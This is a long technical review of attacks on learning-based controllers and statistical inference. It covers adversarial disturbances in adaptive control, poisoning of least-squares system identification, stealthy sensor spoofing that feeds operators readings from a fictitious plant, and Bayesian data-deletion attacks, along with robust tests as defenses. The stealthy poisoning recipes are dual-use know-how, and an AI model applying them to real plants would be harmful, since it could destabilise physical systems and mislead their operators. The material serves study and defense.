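Ho proves that longer schedules do no better by using exposure, which is the length of the consistent interval multiplied by the size of the state. Exposure measures how far apart the surviving models' predictions are. An agent at the midpoint can be wrong by at most half the exposure, so the next state is at most 1 more than that. Ho shows that the exposure after any transition is at most the length of the interval before it. Exposure therefore never exceeds 2Δ, which gives the peak of 1 + Δ.

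To keep every false model alive indefinitely, the attacker must keep the state small. With Δ = 3, a first push of 0.25 moves the state to 0.25, and later pushes of (1 − a)·0.25 hold it there. These pushes stay within the limit for every a between −3 and 3. The readings fit all the models equally well, so the midpoint stays at 0 and the agent never acts. If a is 1, the attacker needs no push after the first. An agent that knew a would have returned the state to 0 in one step. Over a thousand steps, the midpoint agent therefore accumulates about 250 units of avoidable deviation, even though the state never exceeds 0.25.

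The attacker can hide less at larger states. A push of (α − a)·x makes a transition look exactly like an undisturbed transition of the false model α, but the limit on pushes allows this only if α is within 1/|x| of the true value a. At a state of 4, α must be within 0.25 of a. If the attacker always pushes away from 0 with full force, the agent is left with the values from a to a + 2/X, where X is the largest state from which it has seen a transition. This interval narrows only when the state passes X.

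Random disturbances would keep shrinking the interval. Li and colleagues prove a fast learning rate for elimination, assuming that the disturbances are independent and random, and come arbitrarily close to both limits with positive probability. An attacker who always pushes outward from a positive state never goes near the lower limit. Li and colleagues note that the true model stays in the set even without randomness, but leave open how quickly the set would then shrink. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) also calls visits to the limits important for convergence, and *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) makes the same kind of assumption for nonlinear systems.

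In the scalar system, errors in the models that remain near the truth cause limited harm. If the interval has length 2/X, its midpoint is wrong by at most 1/X, so from any state no larger than X the next state is at most 2. The attacker can therefore cause a deviation above 2 only from a state larger than any the agent has learned from.

### Probing, committing and optimism

The midpoint is the best choice because it has the smallest worst-case error. Ho shows that after the first full push, acting on a value at distance d from the midpoint raises the guaranteed peak by exactly d. At less exposed states, the best agent has some freedom. Three standard ways of learning about a system do worse on this measure.

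Engineers often add small test inputs, called probes, to make a system reveal its behaviour. When the agent probes at a state of 0, the attacker can push in the same direction instead of cancelling the probe. A probe of 0.5 then moves the state to 1.5, which still reveals nothing about a, and the next state can reach 3 × 1.5 + 1 = 5.5. In general, a first probe of size η raises the worst-case peak to 1 + (1 + η)Δ, because the probe is multiplied by the full uncertainty one step before the agent can use what it reveals. Adding the probe to the midpoint rule attains this bound exactly. If the agent chooses its inputs at random, an attacker who knows its strategy but not its random draws can still force an expected peak of at least 1 + Δ, even by fixing every push in advance.

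In another common design, the agent explores for a while and then commits to a fixed estimate. If its test inputs at a state of 0 never exceed 1, the attacker can cancel them all. If the agent then commits to an estimate of 0 when a is actually 3, a push of 1 at every step produces the states 1, 4, 13, 40, which grow without bound because the agent no longer learns. Test inputs above 1 are too large to cancel, but the attacker can add to them. An input of 1.2 and a push of 1 give a state of 2.2, and the next state can be 7.6. Ho proves that, once Δ is at least 1, every design of this kind has a worst-case peak of at least 1 + 2Δ.

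The proof doesn't apply to an agent that waits to commit until the uncertainty is small, but such an agent may never commit, because the attacker can keep the uncertainty large. Ho also considers an agent that waits for the first nonzero state, sends one probe of size Δ + 3, and commits two steps later. Its peak is finite, but for Δ = 3 it is at least 19.

Optimistic agents act on the surviving model with the best achievable result, as the linear-quadratic algorithm in the previous section did. This rule doesn't rank the models under Ho's objective, because an agent that knew a could cancel the dynamics in one step whatever a was. The best achievable peak is therefore the same under every model, and the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties.

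Suppose the agent breaks ties by choosing an end of the interval. With Δ = 3 and a state of 1, it picks a = 3 and plays −3. The attacker sends the state to −5, which leaves values of a from −3 to −1 possible. Whichever end the agent picks next, the other may be the true value, in which case the error of 2 takes the state to a distance of 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 from 0.

An agent can break ties more cautiously by preferring the model that needs the least control effort, which is the one with *a* nearest 0. Suppose *a* is 3 and the state is 1. The attacker could push the state to 4 immediately, but instead applies a push of −1, which takes the state to 2 and keeps the values from 1 to 3 in the set, because it knows the agent will then choose 1. The agent's error is 2, and the next state can reach 5. A midpoint agent would have picked 2, and the next state could have reached only 3.

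| Rule | Proved worst-case peak | Δ = 3 | Δ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 1 + Δ, exact | 4 | 31 |
| Midpoint with a first probe of 0.5 | 1 + 1.5Δ, exact | 5.5 | 46 |
| Explore, then commit | At least 1 + 2Δ | 7 | 61 |
| The same, with no test input above 1 at a zero state | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Optimism, choosing an end of the interval | At least 4Δ − 1 | 11 | 119 |
| Optimism, preferring a near 0 | At least 2Δ − 1, for Δ of 3 or more | 5 | 59 |

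Picking a surviving model at random does not avoid the problem. If the random choices average to the midpoint, the expected result at the critical step is as good as the midpoint's, but the peak exceeds 1 + Δ on some draws.

### When exploration is worth its cost

These penalties depend on judging the agent by its single worst moment. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, solves a related game in which the agent minimises the sum of squared states, and there the best agent explores. In the scalar version, a is either α or −α, and the agent also does not know whether its input moves the state in the expected direction or the opposite one. The agent acts on its best guess when the evidence is strong enough for the current state, and otherwise adds randomness. With α = 3, a state of 1 and no evidence either way, it could play 3 or −3 with equal probability,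 whereas Ho's agent would do nothing.

Rantzer's game differs from Ho's in at least two ways that favour exploration. The attacker incurs a penalty proportional to the square of each push, including any push that cancels a probe. The agent also has to use its inputs to learn what they do, whereas Ho's agent already knows. The two results therefore do not conflict, but comparing them does not show how much of the change comes from the penalty alone.

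*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the approach to systems whose dynamics are known but whose response to a single input is not. In a simulated unstable system with two states, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the response. The disturbances were random noise, so the simulation is a better illustration of when the controller explores than of how well it resists an attacker.

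Ho also shows that regret and worst-case peak can rank the same controllers in opposite orders. The midpoint agent has the best possible guaranteed peak, but the attack that holds the state at 0.25 makes its regret grow in proportion to time. Adding ever larger probes at ever rarer times produces a controller that is outside the normal range for only about log T of the first T steps, but its peak has no limit. A low regret bound, like those for corrupted bandits, therefore does not limit the largest single deviation.

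### Consistent model chasing

The midpoint controller is a special case of consistent model chasing, the method behind Ho and colleagues' cycle of model selection and policy design. Its guarantee concerns the number of mistakes, which are time steps at which the system misses its target.

The design procedure has to supply a robust controller for each candidate model. If the model used at each step is within a margin ρ of the true one, the controller may make at most M mistakes in total. The selection procedure has to return a model that fits all the data so far, and must not change it more than the data require. Over any period, its total movement can be at most γ times the distance between the consistent sets at the start and the end. The number of mistakes is then at most

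M·(2γ·D/ρ + 1)

where D is the diameter of the model class, the largest distance between two models in it.

The proof holds even if the agent never finds the true model. The model selected at the end of a period is consistent with everything that happened in it, so the system behaved as it would have if that model were true. If the models selected earlier in the period were all within ρ of that model, the robust controller's guarantee applies and the agent made at most M mistakes. To cause more mistakes, the attacker has to rule out models so that the selector moves, and the model class limits how much it can move. Under this method, a false model can survive forever, but only while it remains consistent with the results of the agent's actions.

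These general bounds are loose. For the scalar system with Δ = 3, the general bound on the state's size is about 640, but the exact worst case is 4. In a closely related scalar problem, where *a* is between −3 and 3 and the effect of the input is known, the bound on mistakes is about 200. When Ho tested the midpoint controller against 80 kinds of attack, it never made more than 3 mistakes, even with Δ = 25.

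When several numbers are unknown, Ho and colleagues replace the midpoint with the Steiner point, a kind of centre for convex sets, which gives γ = n/2 for n unknowns. Moving to the nearest point that still fits is simpler, but for four unknowns the proved γ is 96 instead of 2. If the consistent sets are not convex, as is generally the case for neural networks, a weaker guarantee applies. It requires stronger conditions on the controller, and its bound on mistakes can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

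Ho and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that had to swing a pole upright and balance it, in 900 settings with different masses, lengths and friction. The agent had noisy measurements, limits on position and acceleration, and no resets. It finished within 12 seconds in 80% of the settings, compared with 99% for a controller that knew the true parameters, and both finished within 50 seconds in every setting. The results are good evidence that the method handles large uncertainty, but an attacker who searches for the worst pushes would be a harder test than 900 fixed settings.

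### Where the exact result stops

The peak of 1 + Δ applies to a state that starts at 0. If the state starts at a distance s of 1 or more, the best guaranteed peak is the larger of s and 1 + Δ·s, which is 7 when Δ = 3 and s = 2. The exact value for starts between 0 and 1 remains open. The peak depends on how uncertain a is, not on its size. If the agent knows only that a lies between 100 and 101, the guaranteed peak is 1.5, provided that the agent can apply inputs as large as it needs. Ho's game allows this, but real motors and valves have limits.

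Ho also assumes exact measurements, but even rounding errors can matter. The calculation divides by the state, so when the state is very close to 0, a tiny error becomes a large one and can cut the interval of possible values in the wrong place. Ho recommends treating such states as 0. An attacker's false reading can misplace the cut at any state.

Ho has no exact answer for systems with several states, but conjectures that with n states the attacker can force about one large deviation per direction, so the peak grows roughly as Δⁿ. With Δ = 3 and four states, the peak would be on the order of 81. Even with two states, the attacker can gain by accepting a smaller deviation now to save uncertainty for a larger one later, which never helps against the midpoint agent in the scalar game.

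The result also requires a to stay constant. If a can change at every step and Δ is below 1, doing nothing keeps the state bounded. Once Δ reaches 1, no agent can guarantee any finite peak. The attacker waits for the agent's input, chooses the sign of a so that a·x points the same way as the input, and adds a push of 1 in that direction. With Δ = 3, the distance from 0 more than triples at every step, and the earlier values of a don't restrict the next one.

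## How far can poisoned records mislead a fitted model and the controller built on it?

To mislead an agent that fits its model by least squares, an attacker has to move the estimate far enough to spoil the controller.

### Two ways to move the estimate

With accurate data, the least-squares error in the scalar system was Σ x(t)·w(t) / Σ x(t)². Russo shows that the same formula holds for poisoned records:

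â − a = Σ x̃(t)·w̃(t) / Σ x̃(t)²

Here x̃(t) is the recorded state, and w̃(t) is the disturbance the true model would need to explain the altered record. By definition, the recorded next state minus the recorded input equals a·x̃(t) + w̃(t), so the least-squares estimate equals the true value a plus the fraction above. The attacker can therefore increase the numerator by making w̃(t) follow the state, or reduce the denominator by making the recorded states smaller.

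Suppose a is 0.5 and there are a thousand separate records, half from a state of 4 and half from −4. The attacker changes every next state by 1.2. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the estimate typically moves by about 0.01. If each change has the same sign as the state, the estimate rises by exactly 0.3 and the residuals don't change, because a system with a = 0.8 and the same disturbances would have produced these records.

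A single record in which the state went from 4 to 2 without a disturbance gives an estimate of 2/4, or 0.5. If the attacker changes the recorded starting state to 2, the denominator halves and the estimate becomes 1. A real disturbance of the same size would also shift the estimate twice as far in a record that starts from 2 as in one that starts from 4.

When the effect of the input is also unknown, the system is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), and the denominator becomes a matrix built from the recorded states and inputs. The data then need excitation in every direction, which large signals alone don't guarantee. If the recorded input is always −0.5 times the recorded state, for example, the data determine only a − 0.5b, so a = 0.7, b = 0.5 fits exactly as well as a = 0.95, b = 1. Russo also gives general error bounds that depend only on the total size of the recorded signals, but a step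 in the proof is valid only for a single unknown parameter.

### An input record that looks normal

Russo's main example has a = 0.7 and b = 0.5. The user drives the system with random inputs from a standard normal distribution. The attacker leaves the states alone and replaces every recorded input with an independent draw from the same distribution. Tests of the input record don't detect this, because the false inputs are distributed like the real ones and are just as unpredictable.

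But the recorded inputs are now unrelated to what happened next. As the number of records grows, the estimate of a still tends to 0.7 and the estimate of b tends to 0, so the user concludes that the input has no effect.

Russo proposes to detect this with an F-test, which checks whether the input helps to explain the data. The user fits the model once without the input and once with it, and compares the sums of squared residuals, S₁ and S₂. With T records, the statistic for this system is

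F = (S₁ − S₂)·(T − 3) / S₂

If the input has no effect, F exceeds about 4 only one time in twenty. The table gives Russo's values for unpoisoned records, then for poisoned records.

| Standard deviation of the disturbance | 30 records | 100 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 723 / 0.56 | 2,272 / 0.08 | 25,274 / 0.004 |
| 1 | 7.35 / 0.45 | 29.05 / 0.62 | 233.35 / 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.84 / 0.20 |

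The test works well when disturbances are small or moderate. It fails in the last row because honest records also give values far below 4. Russo says that a thousand records are enough to see a difference there, but the user would need about three thousand for an 80% chance that honest data pass the threshold. Moreover, a low value is suspicious only if the user already knows that the input should matter.

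An attacker who keeps part of the real input in the record can pass the F-test. If the attacker records 0.3 times the real input plus 0.95 times independent noise, the false record still has the right distribution, but the estimate of b tends to 0.15. With a thousand records and a disturbance of standard deviation 1, F is about 18, so the input clearly seems to matter. A controller designed to cancel the state should apply −1.4·x, but with this estimate it applies about −4.7·x. The next state is then about −1.6 times the present one, so the system is unstable.

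### Testing the residuals

When the attacker replaces the inputs entirely, the effect of the real inputs ends up in the residuals, whose variance rises from 1 to 1.25 (middle row of the table). A user who knows the variance of the disturbance can test for this. With a thousand honest records, the measured variance usually lies within 0.09 of 1, so 1.25 is well outside the usual range. With thirty records, it usually lies within about 0.5 of 1, so the attack goes unnoticed. Partial replacement raises the variance to about 1.23, so this test would catch it in a thousand records even though the F-test does not.

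Changes to the recorded states leave another trace, because each false reading affects two transitions. If the attacker adds 1 to one reading and a is 0.7, the disturbance needed to explain the first transition rises by 1 and the one needed to explain the second falls by 0.7. Neighbouring residuals therefore become correlated, whereas those of a correct model with independent disturbances are not. A correlation test measures the correlation between residuals one step apart, two steps apart and so on.

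Russo first tried an attack that ignores these tests. It makes the residuals as large as possible within a limit on the size of the changes, as an indirect way to increase the model's error. On a simulated system with four states and 200 records, the residual test easily detected even small attacks.

The stealthy version of the attack directly maximises the model's error within set limits. The changes to the states and inputs can be at most a fraction δ of the originals' size. The sum of squared residuals, the F statistic and 25 measures of correlation must each stay within a fraction δ of their values on the unaltered data. With 500 records, the attacker has 2,504 numbers to choose. Computing ten attacks on one data set took about seven hours on a desktop computer.

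At δ = 0.05, the average error was about 2 in the matrix A and about 0.15 in B. An error of 2 means that for some state of size 1, the predicted next state is off by 2, while the disturbances had a standard deviation of only 0.1. This attack did more than twice the damage of the easily detected attack at the same δ. The test statistics looked normal, and a search for unusually influential records found nothing.

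These results come from ten simulated data sets. Russo reports the statistics but does not measure how often a test would raise an alarm. At δ = 0.05, an attack can change the residuals by up to about 1.6 times their normal random variation, just within the usual limit of 2. At δ = 0.1, it can change them by up to about 3.1 times, so an attack that used the whole allowance could be detected.

All residual tests check only whether some linear model explains the records, not whether that model is the right one. An attacker who can change the records by any amount could replace the whole history with data simulated from a different linear system with ordinary noise. The residuals would then look normal, and only a user with independent knowledge of the system could detect the substitution.

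### A problem inside a problem

Most of these attacks have the same mathematical form, called a two-level or bi-level optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the data, knowing that the learner will then choose the best controller for those data:

maximise harm(K) over altered data D̃

where K minimises the learner's loss on D̃, and D̃ is within the attacker's budget

The attacker has to know how the controller K responds to each change in the data. For the scalar least-squares estimate, adding a small amount to the next state in record t moves â by x(t)/Σ x(t)² times that amount. If the budget limits the sum of squared changes, the best attack changes each next state in proportion to x(t), the state before it. The attack that moved the estimate by 0.3 above followed this pattern.

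For other learners, the slope of the loss is zero at the learner's optimum, and differentiating that condition shows the attacker how the optimum moves when the data change. A program can then alter the data step by step in the direction that increases the harm. It may stop at an attack that no small change improves, even though a different attack would do much more harm. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the learner is safe.

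*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who alters only the recorded rewards. The learner fits the system's dynamics and a quadratic cost by least squares, then computes the best linear controller for them. The attacker knows this procedure and has the original data. An attack on rewards alone leaves the fitted dynamics accurate.

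Ma and colleagues tested data poisoning on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane, using 400 records of its position, velocity, applied force and reward. With honest records, the learned controller drives the vehicle to the point (0, 0). The attacker changed the recorded rewards to make it go to (0, 1) and stop there. The controller learned from the poisoned records matched the attacker's target controller to the precision reported, and the vehicle went close to the new destination. The changes had a total size of 0.73 (the square root of the sum of their squares), about 0.6% of the rewards' own total of 112.94, measured the same way.

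The attack mainly added a constant force, which moved the point where the vehicle comes to rest. It left the controller's response to position and velocity almost unchanged. To detect the attack, the user would have to compare the fitted cost with the intended one, because the model's predictions would still match the real vehicle.

### Controllers fitted without a model

Some methods skip the model and fit a controller directly to recorded inputs and outputs. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied one called virtual reference feedback tuning. The user specifies how the controlled system should behave. The method computes the target signal that would have produced the recorded outputs if the system had behaved that way, and subtracts the outputs from it to get the error a controller would have seen. It then uses least squares to fit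 a controller that turns those errors into the recorded inputs.

The controller parameters are still fitted to records, so the two ways of moving an estimate still apply. For example, if the attacker halves every recorded output, the errors halve and every fitted controller parameter doubles. Russo and Proutiere give a bound on how far an attack can move the parameters, which suggests that exciting data protect the learner. However, the bound uses the excitation in the original outputs and does not account for an attacker reducing it. Shrinking the outputs towards zero makes the parameters grow without limit, contrary to the bound.

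Russo and Proutiere also simulated attacks on a flexible transmission, a standard test problem, with 512 records and a controller with six parameters. The attacker tried to maximise the learner's loss on the original data. The table shows how often the resulting controller made the system unstable when the original inputs were random. The limits are percentages of the size of the original signals.

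| Limit on input changes | Outputs changed by up to 1% | Up to 3.7% | Up to 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

Random noise amounting to 20% of the input did little damage, so the harm comes from how the attacker arranges the changes. The results were less regular when the original input was a single pulse. With input changes of 20%, the share of unstable systems fell from 47.1% to 1.6% as the attacker's limit on output changes rose. Raising that limit should never weaken the best possible attack, but this attacker maximised the loss instead of instability and used a search that can miss the best attack.

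Russo and Proutiere conclude that users should especially check the integrity of their input records, but this advice may not apply to other methods. They also attacked a method that computes a feedback controller from recorded states and inputs, and found it less robust. In preliminary tests, tiny changes to the recorded states alone caused instability. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (2021) applied the loss-maximising attack to a building's temperature controller.

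### Readings from a system that does not exist

*Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers* (Anand, 2025) considers an attacker who can falsify sensor readings but not the operator's record of the inputs. Neither the attacker nor the operator knows the plant's equations. The operator applies test inputs, collects the readings and computes a feedback gain, the matrix K in the rule u = −K·x. The method guarantees a stable system if the readings are accurate.

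The attack works in four steps.

1. The attacker picks a gain that would make the real plant unstable.
2. The attacker designs a fictitious linear system that this gain would stabilise.
3. During the operator's test, the attacker feeds the real inputs into a simulation of the fictitious system and sends its states to the operator instead of the real readings.
4. The operator computes a gain that is safe for the fictitious system and applies it to the real plant.

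The operator's detector raises an alarm if the readings are too large compared with the inputs, but the attacker can always avoid the alarm by making the fictitious system respond more weakly. In Anand's three-state example, the false readings lay in the same range as the real ones without this adjustment. The attacker can keep sending simulated readings after the operator installs the controller, so the operator sees a well-behaved system while the real one goes out of control.

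Anand proves that the operator's method could return the attacker's gain. However, many gains stabilise the fictitious system, and the operator may get one that also works on the real plant. The simulated data also contain no disturbances, which makes them easier to imitate than real measurements.

A second attack is designed to worsen performance rather than cause instability. The operator minimises a cost that measures how strongly random disturbances affect the states and inputs. After three rounds of optimisation, the attack raised this cost about fourfold, from the optimum of 61.7 to 244.5. Different systems can have the same optimal gain, so Anand's claim that any change to the readings must increase the cost does not follow.

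The operator can defend against poisoning by checking that the recorded inputs and states are linearly independent, meaning that no row of the data is a weighted sum of the others. With exciting inputs, unaltered data from a linear plant of known order always pass this check. Anand shows that an attacker who adds the same constant to every reading also passes whenever no weighted sum of the original rows is constant over time. Anand therefore advises operators to choose inputs that make some weighted sum of the rows constant.

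This defence offers limited protection because, even with those inputs, the altered rows are dependent for only one value of the added constant, and the attacker can choose another. It also fails against the fictitious system, whose data pass the check because they come from a proper linear system with exciting inputs.

### Targets out of reach

Even an attacker who can change the data without limit can produce only controllers that the learner would choose for some data. Ma and colleagues' learner always returns a controller that is optimal for some quadratic cost, so their attacker must target such a controller.

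The limits that Rakhsha and colleagues found on altering transitions arise because their agents judge a policy by its average reward per step. This average weights the reward the policy earns in each state by the share of time it spends there. Changing the transitions alters those shares but not the rewards.

Suppose there are two states and two actions. In both states, the attacker's target action gives a reward of 0 and the other action gives 1. No change to the transitions can make always taking the target action the best policy, because it gives 0 per step and always taking the other action gives 1. But if the reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, whichever action the agent takes, the attacker can succeed by making the target action lead to the first state more often than the other action does.

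Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attack succeeds if the target policy beats, by the required margin, each policy that differs from it in a single state. With ten states and three actions, the attacker can therefore check whether an attack works with 20 comparisons, instead of the 59,048 needed to compare the target with every other policy.

Limits on the model class can also rule out harmful controllers. Suppose an agent plays −â·x(t) in the original scalar system and knows that a lies between −0.4 and 0.4. If it keeps its estimate in that range, the error is at most 0.8, so false records cannot make the system unstable. If the agent knows only that a lies between −3 and 3, false records can lead it to an estimate of 3 when a is 0. Each state is then −3 times the previous one plus the disturbance, so the system is unstable.

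## How can an attacker bend Bayesian beliefs, and what does robust testing offer?

A Bayesian agent never rules out a model completely, but a single forged reading can reverse its beliefs. To compare two models, P and Q, the agent adds up the evidence from each reading:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)]

Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities, or probability densities, that P and Q assign to the reading xᵢ. Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which is positive when the reading favours Q and negative when it favours P. Nothing limits the size of a term, so one reading can outweigh all the others.

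Suppose readings are normally distributed with variance 1 under both models, with mean 0 under P and mean 1 under Q. The log likelihood ratio of Q to P for a reading x is x − 0.5. A typical reading from P contributes −0.5, so nineteen of them contribute about −9.5. An agent that started with even odds now favours P by about 13,000 to 1. If the attacker adds one forged reading of 12, the total rises by 11.5 to about 2, and the agent favours Q by about 7 to 1.

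A reading of 12 is extremely unlikely under both models, since it lies 12 standard deviations from the mean under P and 11 under Q. An agent that assumed a hard limit on noise would have rejected both models. Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other, so a Bayesian agent treats the reading as strong evidence for Q, which fits it slightly better.

The attacker can get the same result without making any single reading look odd. Adding 0.6 to each of twenty typical readings from P changes the total from about −10 to +2.

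### Attacks that forge nothing

An attacker can also bend the agent's beliefs by deleting true readings. Suppose the nineteen readings range from −1.84 to 1.84, spread out as draws from P typically are. Deleting the lowest raises the total by 2.34, and deleting the next lowest raises it by 1.88. After seven deletions the total is +0.9, and the agent favours Q although every remaining reading is genuine. If the attacker can also duplicate readings, six changes are enough, since they can delete the five lowest and copy the highest once.

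Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, developed attacks of this kind for Bayesian models in general. The attacker gives each observation a whole-number weight wᵢ. A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 leaves it alone and 2 adds a copy. The agent then unknowingly computes a weighted posterior,

π_w(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) · Π p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

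where θ stands for the unknown parameters and π(θ) is the agent's prior. The corruption budget limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, and a separate limit applies to the copies of any one observation.

In this version, the attacker specifies a complete target posterior and looks for the weights that bring the agent's posterior closest to it. The search lowers the weight of observations that fit the agent's current beliefs better than the target beliefs, and raises the weight of those that fit the target better. This comparison only requires random samples from the two posteriors, which standard software can produce. The weights must be whole numbers, but if fractions were allowed, the problem would be convex and a search could not get stuck at a poor solution. The attacker can solve the fractional problem and round the result, or change one observation at a time.

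The same method works on an agent estimating the parameter a in the scalar system of the earlier sections. Suppose the agent has a thousand transitions from a state of 4, and the disturbances are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker subtracts the input from each next state and deletes the hundred transitions with the lowest results. This raises the estimate of a by only about 0.024, which hardly matters for control. But the standard deviation of the agent's posterior is about 0.004, so the true value is almost six standard deviations from the estimate, and the agent nearly rules it out.

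More data makes this worse, because if the attacker keeps deleting a tenth of the records, the shift stays the same while the posterior narrows. The shift is also proportional to the size of the disturbances, which fits Carreau and colleagues' observation that noisy data sets are easier to manipulate.

### Aiming at one number or one decision

Most attackers care about only one part of the agent's beliefs, or about what the agent does with them. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, let the attacker choose a few posterior averages and leave the rest of the posterior unspecified. If h(θ) is the quantity of interest, such as one coefficient in a regression, its average under the weighted posterior changes with the weight of observation i at the rate

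∂E_w[h(θ)] / ∂wᵢ = Cov_w(h(θ), log p(xᵢ | θ))

The covariance on the right is positive when the parameter values that make h large also tend to make the observation probable. Giving that observation more weight then raises the average of h, and deleting it lowers the average. In the example with P and Q, h can be 1 if Q is true and 0 otherwise. The covariance is then proportional to x − 0.5, so an attacker who wants the agent to believe Q deletes the lowest readings first, as above.

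A Bayesian agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, and expected utility is also a posterior average. To make the agent choose a particular action, the attacker picks weights that give that action a higher expected utility than every alternative. The attacker can check whether the attack will work by sampling from the weighted posterior.

The table shows four attacks on real data, two by Carreau and colleagues and two by Naveiro and colleagues. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the unknown value with 95% probability according to the posterior.

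| Data | Observations changed | Conclusion before | Conclusion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 404 houses | 30 deleted or duplicated (7%) | Coefficient for number of rooms is 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Trial of microcredit in Mexico, 16,560 businesses | 20 deleted or duplicated (0.12%) | Effect on profit is −4.71, with a range that includes 0 | 6.28 (0.02 to 12.43) |
| Zinc in soil along the river Meuse, 152 sites | 20 deleted (13%) | Coefficient for frequent flooding is 0.42 (0.18 to 0.66) | 0.05 (−0.21 to 0.30) |
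| Radon in Minnesota, 919 homes | 7 deleted (0.76%) | Treat a new home for radon | Do nothing |

In the Boston attack, the attacker specified a full target posterior that left the other coefficients nearly unchanged. The attack mostly deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. The coefficient for a house's age hardly moved, so a user who checked it would have seen nothing unusual. The microcredit attack was less precise and considerably changed the estimated noise level. This suggests it relied on a few businesses with extreme profits, which would explain how 20 records out of 16,560 could reverse the conclusion.

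In the radon case, a regulator has to decide whether to pay 2,000 to treat a new home in Lake County before measuring its radon. With the original data, the expected health cost of not treating the home was 2,188, so treatment was worthwhile. Naveiro and colleagues did not let the attacker delete data from Lake County, but the model assumes that counties resemble one another, so data from each county affect the estimates for the others. Deleting the data for seven homes in five other counties lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its decision was already close, so the result does not show that seven deletions would reverse a clearer decision.

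An attacker can shift one belief further if they don't also try to keep the others in place. In a simulated regression with 200 observations and two correlated predictors, the attacker wanted to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes, an attack on that coefficient alone succeeded, but it also moved the second coefficient from −0.8 to 0.7. An attack that tried to preserve the rest of the posterior moved the first coefficient only to about 0.5 and left the second at −0.6. Naveiro and colleagues also attacked the agent's uncertainty, increasing the posterior variance of a coefficient more than tenfold while barely changing its mean. Such an attack could make a cautious agent treat a well-established fact as uncertain.

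The attackers in these experiments knew the data and the model, and in the radon case also the regulator's costs. But Carreau and colleagues found that attacks designed for two different priors changed similar observations in the Boston data, so an attacker may not need to know the prior. The attacker does need to re-rank the observations as the posterior changes. In the Meuse data, an attack that ranked the sites only once did not reach its target even with 40 deletions. The better attacks deleted sites spread along the river, not just the obvious outliers.

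Removing duplicates is a weak defence, as Carreau and colleagues point out, because real data contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can use deletions alone. Numbering the records as they arrive would reveal gaps if the attacker could not renumber them. Users can also run the attack themselves to see how few deletions would change a decision.

### Clipping each reading's influence

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a defence against forged readings in 1965. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, restate it as a likelihood ratio test in which any ratio above an upper limit counts as that limit, and any ratio below a lower limit counts as the lower one.

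Suppose the agent clips each log ratio at 1.5 and −1.5, so that readings above 2 count as 2 and readings below −1 count as −1. A reading from P now contributes −0.43 on average instead of −0.5, because clipping discards some genuine evidence. The nineteen readings contribute about −8.1, and the forged reading of 12 contributes only 1.5. The expected total is −6.6, so the agent still favours P by about 700 to 1. The attacker would need six forged readings to reverse this, and a forged reading of 12 would have the same effect as a reading of 2.

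Huber derived the limits from the worst an attacker could do. Suppose an attacker forges a fraction e of the data. Of the distributions the attacker could produce under P and under Q, one pair is the hardest to tell apart, and the clipped ratio is exactly that pair's likelihood ratio. No other test has a better worst-case guarantee against forgery at that level.

The best limits therefore depend on e. For the two normal models, Huber's equations give log limits of ±1.5 when e is about 1.2%. When e is 5%, as when the attacker forges one reading in twenty, the best limits are about ±0.95. Tighter limits reduce the damage from each forged reading but also weaken the honest evidence, in this case to about −0.32 per reading.

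Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, object that the agent cannot know e. Forged readings can follow any distribution, including one that looks honest, so the agent cannot tell from the data how many readings are forged. They instead analyse the Scheffé test, which does not need e. The agent finds the set of possible readings that are more probable under P than under Q, and calculates the share of its actual readings that fall in that set. It then picks the model whose predicted share is closer.

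For the two normal models, this set contains every reading below 0.5. Honest readings fall there 69% of the time under P and 31% under Q. In the example, 13 of the 20 readings (65%) are below 0.5, so the agent picks P. The test only counts which side of 0.5 the forged reading falls on, so its size doesn't otherwise matter.

Chen and colleagues prove that the two error probabilities of this test add up to at most

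4·exp(−n·(TV − 2e)²/2)

when TV is greater than 2e. Here n is the number of readings, and TV is the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. For the normal models, TV is 0.69 − 0.31, or about 0.38. With 5% of readings forged, the bound guarantees a total error below 10% after 93 readings.

The test also extends to larger model classes. The agent runs it on every pair of models and selects the model that wins the most comparisons. If the class is finite and contains the true model, then with enough data the selected model's total variation distance from the truth is at most slightly more than 8e. With 1% of the data forged, the probability it assigns to any event is therefore off by at most about 8 percentage points. The agent can run the procedure without knowing e, but must know e to tell how accurate the result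 is.

### How much forgery makes two models indistinguishable

Beyond a certain level of forgery, no test can work. Suppose the attacker chooses a distribution F for the forged readings if P is true, and another distribution G if Q is true. The agent then sees data from one of two mixtures:

(1 − e)·P + e·F  or  (1 − e)·Q + e·G

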